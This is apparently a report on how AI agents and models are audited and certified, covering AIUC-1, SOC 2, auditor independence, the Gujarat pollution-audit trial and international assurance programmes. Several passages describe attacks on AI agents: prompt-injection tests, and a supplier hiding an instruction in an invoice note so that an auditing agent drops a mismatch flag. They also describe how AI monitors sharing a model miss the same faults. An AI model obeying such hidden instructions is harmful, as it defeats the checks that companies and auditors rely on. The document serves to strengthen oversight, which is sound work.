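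Most public descriptions of the testing come from companies that passed it. KPMG (2026), the accounting firm, says its agent platform aIQ Capture went through more than 900 technical tests, including prompt injections and attempts to make it invent answers. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, describes thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents, with tests at least every quarter. KPMG's announcement does not give the number of tests its agent failed or the number of failures the standard allows, so readers can't tell whether the agent was nearly perfect or only just passed.

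At the shop, a competent tester would pose as a customer, paste in fake staff notes and ask for other people's details. An agent that gave out an address this easily would probably fail. Schellman, a firm that sells such audits, argues that agents need their own kind of assessment because their mistakes can spread. Developers can correct a static model's error when they next retrain it, but by then an agent may already have opened private data or set off another process. In the shop's case, the man would still have the address after the agent was retrained.

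AIUC-1's quarterly retesting limits how long a result can stay out of date, but if the shop changes the agent the day after a test, the new version could still go unchecked for about three months. Sensiba says AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, so certificates from different quarters may be based on different requirements.

A large number of tests can also give false comfort if AI models judge the results. Models that share components tend to miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate how many independent opinions a group of *n* AI auditors provides:

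effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how closely the auditors' misses coincide, from 0 for no correlation to 1 for identical misses. Ten auditors with a ρ of 0.5 provide about 1.8 independent opinions, and adding more cannot raise the total above two. The formula is a simplification, but Ghanem and Al-Bander also cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families amounted to roughly two independent votes. An assessor who uses AI to grade an agent should therefore choose a different kind of model from the agent's own and have people check some of the results.

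Buyers also need to know exactly what the assessor tested. KPMG's certificate covers aIQ Capture, but in its announcement the firm also calls itself the first of the Big Four accounting firms "to achieve AIUC-1 certification". A hurried reader could take that as a verdict on all of the firm's AI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns customers against such misreadings. He runs Schellman and has a commercial interest in more thorough audits, but the warning applies to all three schemes. A SOC 2 report can leave out the agent altogether, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may cover only one division of a company.

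AIUC accredits the auditors for its own standard. It gave Sensiba provisional accreditation first and then full accreditation, which Sensiba (2026) announced on 4 November. For ISO/IEC 42001, a separate body such as ANAB accredits the certifier. Because AIUC sets the standard, accredits the auditors and also sells insurance for AI agents, a buyer has less outside evidence that the auditors are competent and impartial.

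In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai says it pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and includes quarterly retesting. The combination makes sense because, at the shop, the SOC 2 work could reveal that a former engineer can still log in to the customer database, while the AIUC-1 tests could reveal that the agent gives out addresses. Neither fully replaces an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which might show that nobody has the authority to switch the agent off at a weekend.

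### Why nobody can be certified to the NIST framework

Vendors often mention the AI Risk Management Framework alongside these schemes. The US standards institute NIST published it in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. It has four parts, called functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and culture. "Map" covers what a system is for and whom it could harm. "Measure" covers testing and tracking risks, and "manage" covers deciding which risks to treat and responding when something goes wrong. The framework also describes what makes AI trustworthy, including reliability, safety, security, privacy and fairness.

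The framework has no pass mark. Under "measure", for instance, an organisation should evaluate its system's security and resilience and document the results, but the framework does not specify how many prompt injections the shop should try or how many the agent must resist. NIST does not certify companies against the framework or run a scheme for others to do so, so "NIST-certified" can't be a meaningful claim, at least for this framework. An auditor can still use it as a reference, as *A new frontier* notes in the Journal of Accountancy, but someone has to turn it into criteria first. "Assessed against the NIST framework" can therefore be a meaningful claim if the assessor publishes those criteria. Some US states refer to the framework in their AI laws even though it has no pass mark.

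NIST added a supplement on generative AI to its framework in July 2024. A year later, the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those edits would narrow the range of harms the framework describes, but a company still could not pass or fail it. A vendor that says it follows the framework should state which version it used.

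### Copied SOC 2 reports

A buyer who understands what a SOC 2 report covers still has to ask whether the accountant did the work. In 2026 the AICPA warned repeatedly that some had not. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (February 2026) describes dozens of software vendors that help companies prepare for an examination. Their tools can save time by collecting evidence automatically, but some vendors promise results in weeks or even hours and pass clients to networks of accounting firms, many of them small. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, said that any five reports from such a source could be "exactly the same, with a different client logo". A rushed examiner may also take the client's word where the standards call for more thorough checks.

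By April, Pawlicki was describing a more serious problem, in which some vendors allegedly promised clean opinions and drafted standard reports for accountants who had taken no part in the work. Such a report might look much like a real one, but it would give a buyer no independent evidence.

In May the AICPA told peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, how to look for copied reports. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that checking one file is often not enough, because a copied report can look reasonable on its own. A reviewer who sees warning signs, such as an implausibly short timetable, may select about five engagements from different partners and compare the reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If these are identical and ignore each client's risks, the work does not meet professional standards.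 The firm may then have to change its quality controls or have an outsider review its completed engagements. The AICPA planned to start contacting the reviewers of firms with SOC 2 practices on 1 June.

These warnings show that the problem is real, but not how common it is. The AICPA has given no count of copied reports, and Pawlicki says most accounting firms use the tools properly. Several of the critics work for firms that compete with the cheap providers. The new instructions to reviewers are stronger evidence than the critics' complaints, since the AICPA would have little reason to scrutinize its own members more closely over a few cases. Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, also urged company boards to question reports from "SOC audit mills".

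Buyers with several suppliers can apply the same test by comparing the reports they receive. A small company with only one report can't, but it can ask the accountant how they chose their samples and check whether the controls fit the supplier's business. For the shop, a report that never mentions the agent would be a bad sign. ISO/IEC 42001 audits may be open to similar shortcuts, since they also depend heavily on documents and samples. Technical tests are harder to copy from one client to the next, as long as the assessor runs them on each agent.

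## Who pays and supervises the auditor

The accountants who allegedly signed copied SOC 2 reports had an obvious motive, since the companies paying for the reports wanted clean ones. Most AI auditors also work for the company they examine. On 29 September 2026, the White House released an accord in which leading AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. They plan to do so by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). But Desai notes that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

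### The parts of independence

An auditor can depend on a company in at least six ways.

| Part | Question to ask | How the company can gain influence |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Who pays, and how much of the auditor's income comes from this client? | It can threaten to take its business away |
| Choice | Who picks the auditor, and who can dismiss it? | It can hire the most lenient bidder |
| Scope | Who decides which systems and risks the auditor examines? | It can leave out the system it worries about |
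| Access | Who controls the data, the models and the staff's time? | It can withhold evidence, or end access after a bad finding |
| Publication | Who decides what outsiders may read? | It can bury the report or quote only the good parts |
| Career ties | Have the auditors worked for the company, do they own its shares, or do they hope for a job there? | It may not need to do anything |

An auditor can be independent of the company it audits in one respect and dependent on it in another. A university researcher with a public grant can test a chatbot and publish whatever she finds, but the company can close her account. An accounting firm under contract can read the company's internal records, but the company chose the firm, agreed the scope and can keep the report private. As of 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations,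 but it still needed their permission to test unreleased models.

AI systems that do some of the auditing can share the weaknesses of the system they examine. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales and use the lowest grade as the overall one.

| Grade | Party: who controls the auditor? | Substrate: what technology do the two systems share? | Evidence: who could have altered the records? |
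|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, prompts, filters and tools | Anyone, since the system describes its own conduct |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, but shared tools, filters or hosting | The company or its AI provider, which keeps the logs |
| 2 | An outside body that the audited company pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Nobody could alter the records unnoticed afterwards, but the provider could have faked them at the start |
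| 3 | An outside body that a third party appoints and pays | No shared AI components, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Only someone who broke the secure hardware that produced the records |

They apply the scales to an AI agent that compares a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flags any mismatch. A supplier might hide an instruction in a note that makes the agent drop a flag, or an employee might edit the log later. If the agent writes its own monthly report, the audit gets a grade of 0 on all three scales. If the internal audit department brings in a second agent, built on the same model and reading the provider's ordinary logs, the party and evidence grades rise to 1. The overall grade stays at 0 because the hidden instruction would probably fool the second agent too. An outside firm with another vendor's model, fixed matching rules and tamper-evident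 records would reach grade 2. To reach grade 3, the company would have to let someone else appoint and pay the auditor.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how often each audit would find and report a fault that the agent had missed. Averaged over four kinds of fault, the rate is zero for the self-report, 3 per cent for the internal audit and 84 per cent for the outside firm. But hiring an outsider does not guarantee a better audit. The rate is 29 per cent for an outside firm that uses the same model family as the agent, and 56 per cent for an internal team with independent technology and secure records.

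These figures follow from assumptions and do not measure real audits. The calculation assumes that an internal team reports 60 per cent of the faults it finds, a hired firm 90 per cent and a regulator's appointee all of them, so the benefit of an outside payer is built in. The grades leave out scope. An auditor could get the top grade for secure records that cover only half the invoices, and Ghanem and Al-Bander say a high grade on a badly designed audit produces only "well-attested irrelevance".

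### Why reports might drift towards good news

The argument against letting companies pay their own auditors is that a company prefers good news and can hire someone else next time, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient. Lenient auditors then win more work, and reports gradually become more favourable, even if nobody sets out to lie.

Companies pay for most third-party audits of their own algorithms. They can easily switch auditors where many firms offer the same service, as with SOC 2. A frontier developer has fewer firms to choose from, but it can stop commissioning audits where no law requires them. Whether a company prefers a favorable report depends on who will read it. A company that hires hackers to find security flaws before criminals do wants to hear about every flaw, but it may feel differently if the report is going to customers or a regulator.

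The argument also assumes that readers can't tell a lenient report from a strict one. If they could, nobody would pay for a lenient one. Defenders of the usual arrangement reply that auditors need a good reputation to win business. This need restrains auditors only if the public eventually learns which reports were wrong, whereas the client knows about the leniency at once.

There is some evidence from other industries that assessors come to favor the clients who pay them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. The paper also cites psychological research suggesting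 that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial, even if they mean to be honest.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested the argument in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting plants to file a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to audit. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

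The trial covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two regions. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
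3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, typically within about ten days.
4. In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system, which showed that auditors often underreported pollution. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Auditors reported 73 per cent of plants just under the limit, compared with 19 per cent in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

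The new system cut these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. The audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the pool paid them. This suggests that the reform changed how auditors behaved, rather than merely attracting more honest ones. Some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, auditors under the new system placed 39 per cent of plants just below the limit, while the colleges found 14 per cent there.

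Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real, including the plants' long records of violations.

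The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts and often still exceeded it. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. So honest reports seem to have reduced pollution because plants expected the regulator to act on them.

The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They expect the parts to depend on one another. If a pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses who it is, the plant can pick a lenient one. If nobody repeats the auditor's readings, the plant can bribe the auditor it is assigned.

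### How far it carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. The closest match in AI is probably the bias audit of an ordinary product, such as the CV-screening tool. There are many vendors and a fair number of possible auditors, and a second auditor can recalculate the selection rates from the same logs. A public body could assign auditors and check a fifth of their work, much as in Gujarat.

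The Gujarat approach would be harder to apply to frontier AI. The trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, but only a few organisations can examine a frontier developer in depth, so choosing among them at random would change little. Repeat readings would also be harder to compare, because a developer can alter a model within ten days and two skilled teams attacking the same model may honestly get different results. An inspector could still rerun a sample of the tests on a frozen copy of the model, which would expose invented results but not show whether the auditor had chosen easy tests. More honest audits also may not lead to safer models until a regulator can penalise a developer for a bad report, as Gujarat's could penalise a plant.

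The experiment is strong evidence that letting the audited party choose and pay its auditor can corrupt the audit. It can't show how badly this distorts AI audits, because nobody has comparable repeat readings for them.

### Enron, Wirecard and the 737 MAX

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. It risked losing both sources of income if it audited Enron strictly. Congress responded to the collapse with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to companies they audit and created a board to supervise auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, as Duflo and colleagues note,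 but Congress did not adopt the idea.

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion turned out to be missing. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself, and had not asked a Singapore bank directly whether the money was there. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's terms, the evidence grade was close to 0. Changing who paid the auditor would not have fixed this unless the auditor had also insisted on better evidence.

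A company that employs its own certifiers can influence both what they see and what they report. The Boeing employees who certified parts of the 737 MAX for the US aviation regulator depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. Boeing also failed to tell some of the regulator's staff how far it had expanded the role of a flight-control system that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. That system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

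### Changing how the money flows

A revenue cap limits how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. European rules for financial audits call for extra safeguards when a client listed on a stock exchange provides more than 15 per cent of a firm's fees for three years in a row. Under a strict cap at that level, an auditor would need at least seven clients of similar size, which is a lot for a specialist in frontier AI. A cap on the firm's total revenue might also miss pressure on individual partners and local offices. Enron provided less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the pressure fell on the partners and the local office that depended on it.

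Under pooled payment, developers would pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and the fund would pay the auditors, so no developer would pay its own auditor directly. Someone would still have to run the fund, and if the developers did so together, an auditor who upset one of them could lose work from all of them. A flat fee also suits a standard factory visit better than a frontier audit, because the cost of a frontier audit depends on how much the auditor finds.

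Companies that are assigned an auditor can't shop for a lenient one, and assignment was part of the package of reforms that worked in Gujarat. Developers can object that an auditor they didn't choose would see their trade secrets and might lack the right skills. A public body could meet much of that objection by screening auditors for security and competence, and by letting a company reject one auditor without choosing the replacement. Brundage and colleagues propose a milder step. They suggest standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for companies to shop for favourable auditors, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives, so these ideas have little history outside their Gujarat trial.

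The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, has tried to set minimum terms for third-party evaluations. Its AEF-1 standard, published in late 2025, covers independence, access and transparency. An evaluator can cite it when a developer offers a contract that gives the evaluator too little access or the developer too much control over publication. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and the developer may find another evaluator who will accept the contract. The standard would have more force if regulators or insurers refused to rely on evaluations that did not meet it.

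### A small pool of experts

Many people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so at a frontier company. These companies pay staff partly in shares, which someone who leaves to become an auditor may keep. If an evaluator owns $500,000 of shares in the developer she is examining, a finding that cuts the company's value by a tenth would cost her $50,000, even if a government pays her salary. An evaluator who owns shares in a rival would instead be tempted to make the developer look worse.

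Auditors who own shares in an AI company can disclose them, sell them or stay out of audits that involve the company. Disclosure is easy, but it leaves the auditor with a financial incentive to favor the company. Selling removes that incentive, although owners of private shares may have to wait for a chance to sell. If every former employee with shares stayed out, some audits would lose their best-qualified people. A reasonable compromise would let them explain how the company's systems work but bar them from leading the audit or signing its conclusion.

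Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. Auditors who must wait before joining a client have less reason to write a lenient report in the hope of being hired. A wait before auditing a former employer reduces the risk of people judging their own work or their friends'. Both waits shrink the already small pool of qualified people, and neither addresses auditors who own shares in AI companies. Cooling-off periods may be easier to introduce for the people who sign reports than for every technical specialist on the team.

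Professional training could enlarge the pool of auditors over time. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government planned a consortium to work on the foundations of an assurance profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics. It launched the consortium in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for computing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). A voluntary code can guide honest auditors, but to restrain the others, a profession needs to inspect its members' work and expel those who break the rules. Buyers also need a reason to avoid auditors who have been expelled.

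### Who supervises the auditors

Registers and licences let a public authority decide who may audit. California's auditor register and the FRONTIER Act's licences are American examples. The authority can exclude unqualified auditors and remove ones it has approved. But Gujarat already had certified auditors, compulsory rotation and a threat of disqualification, and the reports were still false, so the authority also has to check some of the auditors' work.

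A public supervisor can do that, and can also demand documents that a private body might never see. The main objection is that governments may lack the skill or the will to supervise auditors well. In 2019, after the Financial Times reported irregularities at Wirecard, Germany's financial regulator filed a criminal complaint against the newspaper's journalists. In the United States, the head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, resigned in July 2026 after about three months in the job. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, adds that the administration had replaced its original choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. The government lost an expert because of a strict rule on career ties, and the turnover weakened continuity at CAISI.

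### The proposed industry standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed supervision that is part private and part public. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe FINRA as an industry-funded body that oversees US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

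Hassabis's body would also answer to the federal government and get most of its money from industry. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train for them, and would encourage a market of third-party auditors to help.

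Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from the start. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with volunteers but asked for a clear path to compulsory rules. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

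FINRA's record gives some grounds for doubt. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the brokers who fund it, and that a former head of enforcement thinks some large brokers find its fines cheaper than obeying the rules. SLCG, a consultancy, found that FINRA labelled no firms high-risk in the first year it had the power to. SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label, though it advises law firms that work on securities disputes and so has an interest in finding fault.

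By September the plan no longer included federal oversight. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

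The new body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undecided. Without a public supervisor, no agency could correct it the way the SEC can correct FINRA. The companies would fund the body that certifies their auditors, so an auditor could face the same pressure from the whole industry that it now faces from one client.

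The shortlist for science adviser shows how small the pool of experts is. It included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on their lists. Both have rare expertise, but METR might need the new body's certificate, and Christiano already has ties to both a developer and the government's testers.

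A shared body could still improve on the present system if it collected fees from developers, assigned their auditors and paid inspectors to repeat some of the tests. It would then resemble the Gujarat reform, if a public authority could overrule it. The functions reported in September include certifying auditors, but not assigning or paying them.

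## International principles and national assurance programmes

The AI companies' standards body is still a plan, but governments have been agreeing on principles for AI since 2019. Nearly all of the resulting documents favour testing, transparency or accountability, and few oblige anyone to let an outsider check an AI system. A government can adopt a framework to four different degrees:

1. It endorses the framework, usually by signing a declaration.
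2. It reports on the framework, or companies publish reports on how they follow it.
3. It uses the framework in testing or procurement, for example by asking for test results before it buys a CV-screening tool.
4. It requires the framework by law.

These grades rank a government's commitment, not the quality of the checks. A law may let a company assess itself, while a voluntary scheme may use an independent tester.

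| Instrument | Grade of adoption | Does an outsider check companies or systems? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Endorsed | No |
| UNESCO recommendation | Endorsed, with some reporting by countries | No |
| G7 Hiroshima code | Reported on | The OECD checks that reports are complete, not that they are true |
| Council of Europe convention | Endorsed by states that sign, binding on those that ratify once it is in force | Each state decides |
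| Paris Call | Endorsed | "Where appropriate" |
| UN risk framework | Proposed | Proposed |
| UK programme | Used in government projects | Only if the buyer or vendor wants it |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Used in testing | In the assurance pilot, yes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Risk management required, verification encouraged | Only if the company wants it |
| Japan's AI law | General duties in law, with voluntary guidance on testing | No |
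| China's registration of generative AI | Required | Regulators review the company's assessment |

### Principles and a treaty

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under the principles, the organisations behind an AI system should answer for how it works and keep records that let others trace its decisions. The principles set no threshold for compliance, and nobody audits companies against them. They have mainly influenced the drafting of laws. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both define an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD. This helps auditors in different countries agree on what counts as an AI system, but not on what to test.

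UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. It is more explicit about assurance than the OECD's text, and calls for impact assessments, audits and protection for whistleblowers. UNESCO offers a readiness assessment to help countries follow the Recommendation, and dozens have used it to review their laws, skills and institutions. The assessment might show that a country has nobody able to audit hiring software, but it does not test whether a particular hiring tool discriminates.

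The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. Article 16 requires each party to have measures for finding and reducing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must also require testing before a system's first use "where appropriate". Each state chooses how to deal with private companies, so one could order outside audits, another could publish advice on self-testing, and both might comply. The Council has published a method for assessing these risks, but states do not have to use it.

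### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 countries wrote the Hiroshima code of conduct in 2023 for developers of advanced AI. It lists 11 actions, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly on a system's limits. In February 2025 the OECD opened a voluntary reporting framework for the code. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, describe the framework's first version as 39 questions on subjects from security to the labelling of AI-generated content. Companies answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers.

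By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a Korean preparatory school reported in both years. The Paris transport operator RATP first reported in 2026. None of the reports came from a company based in China.

In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version, with different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it, and the OECD asked for reports by 1 September so it could include them in its next review. By mid-November only about 20 of those organisations had a 2026 report on the public list. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those without one.

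Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Companies wrote about their red-teaming but rarely gave results such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate safeguards in place from those they were planning or piloting. Some large developers answered with links to their own web pages, which they can change later. A buyer comparing two vendors might learn that both had privacy policies but little about how either kept personal data out of its model's answers.

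The OECD does not try to fill these gaps. According to *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. In the accountants' terms, the reports have a responsible party and intended users but no practitioner, so they are disclosure and not assurance. The OECD says that its recognition of a company does not certify compliance with the code.

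Companies that took part also opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*. They have a point, because in a voluntary scheme a company that disclosed a failed test would rank below one that did not disclose one. Bogen and colleagues suggest other ways to make the reports more useful. Companies could state which parts an outsider has audited, who did the work, when, and what they found. Governments could also count a good report in a company's favour when they buy AI, which would move the code up to the third grade.

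Several participants told the OECD that writing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and got technical, legal and executive staff talking to each other. Customers have no way to verify these benefits inside companies. Bogen and colleagues found that even among the seventeen organisations that took part in the task force advising on the framework, fewer than half had submitted a report.

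### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In a general passage, the signatories commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". Frontier developers make a weaker commitment to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with "existing practices and arrangements". Under this wording, a developer that already lets outsiders query its chatbot for three weeks could argue that it need do nothing more.

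The text does not specify who decides when evaluation is appropriate, how much access evaluators should get, or any deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, adds that it contains no shared limits on risk, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test results and red-teaming methods. This promise has received less notice but may turn out to be more useful, because keeping it would at least let outsiders compare what different evaluators found.

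The list of signatories has grown. On the first day Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The Government.nl version lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan. Two weeks later Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He also argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before entering a market. That requirement would raise the Call to the fourth grade, but regulators would first need criteria precise enough to show that a company had broken them.

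Macron was speaking by video to a summit in Barbados on 23 November, where the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Guterres wants common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. He asked member states to develop the framework within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The framework does not exist yet, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to write it.

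According to allAfrica, a brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI found that models perform far worse and can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. Good test results in English are therefore weak evidence of how the same chatbot will answer in a creole. The panel recommends that countries test systems in their own languages, and Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity-building.

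### Britain's market for assurance

Britain has decided to build up a market in AI assurance before requiring anyone to buy it. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government estimated that the market had 524 companies in 2024, which employed about 12,500 people and contributed £1.01 billion in gross value added (roughly, sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services). It thinks this contribution could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. Many of these companies are not independent auditors, and the government says third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market.

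The UK government admits that it does not know how good assurance firms' services are. It cites a report by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, which suggested that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. The government considered three remedies: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes that assurance firms use, and accrediting the firms. It chose to start with the professionals and postponed the other two. Its roadmap did not cover certifying AI products.

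It gave several reasons for waiting. There are still few technical standards to certify or accredit anyone against. Assurance firms combine different processes for each client, so a certificate for one process might cover only part of a job. Certifying a method now could suggest that experts agree on it when they do not, and would make it harder to change later. Cost was another concern. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and the expense has kept many firms out.

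These are good reasons not to certify bad methods, but in the meantime careless assurance firms can probably undercut careful ones. The government's consortium is supposed to help. BCS leads its work on professional standards, and the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute lead on measurement, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* by techUK, a trade association that leads the consortium's industry group. The government also set up a fund of £11 million, about 1 per cent of what it says the sector contributes in a year, for new ways to assure highly capable AI. The first round is planned for spring 2026.

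In September 2026 the UK government also published its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) for teams that design, run or procure products that use AI. The UK government's *Purpose of the Toolkit* says it includes questions to uncover hidden risks and a record of each risk and what the team is doing about it. It follows the Orange Book, the government's general risk management guide. A department buying the CV-screening tool could use it to record the danger of biased scores and assign someone to deal with it. But the toolkit is a starting point for a team's own work and does not supply an outside auditor. The science ministry, DSIT, has developed a self-assessment tool for smaller businesses. DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* explains that many of these businesses found existing standards too complex to navigate.

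### Singapore's paired tests

Singapore also began with self-testing and later brought in outsiders. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a framework and software toolkit built around 11 principles. A company tests its own system for fairness, robustness and explainability, answers questions about its processes and produces a report to share with customers. AI Verify sets no pass mark, so if the CV vendor used it to show an employer the gap between men's and women's scores, the employer would have to decide whether the gap was too large.

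In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, which the Singapore government set up to develop the AI Verify toolkit, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired 16 specialist testers with 17 organisations that were using generative AI, including a hospital and a bank. The testers examined whole applications in the settings where people would use them, whereas most published tests of language models examine only the model.

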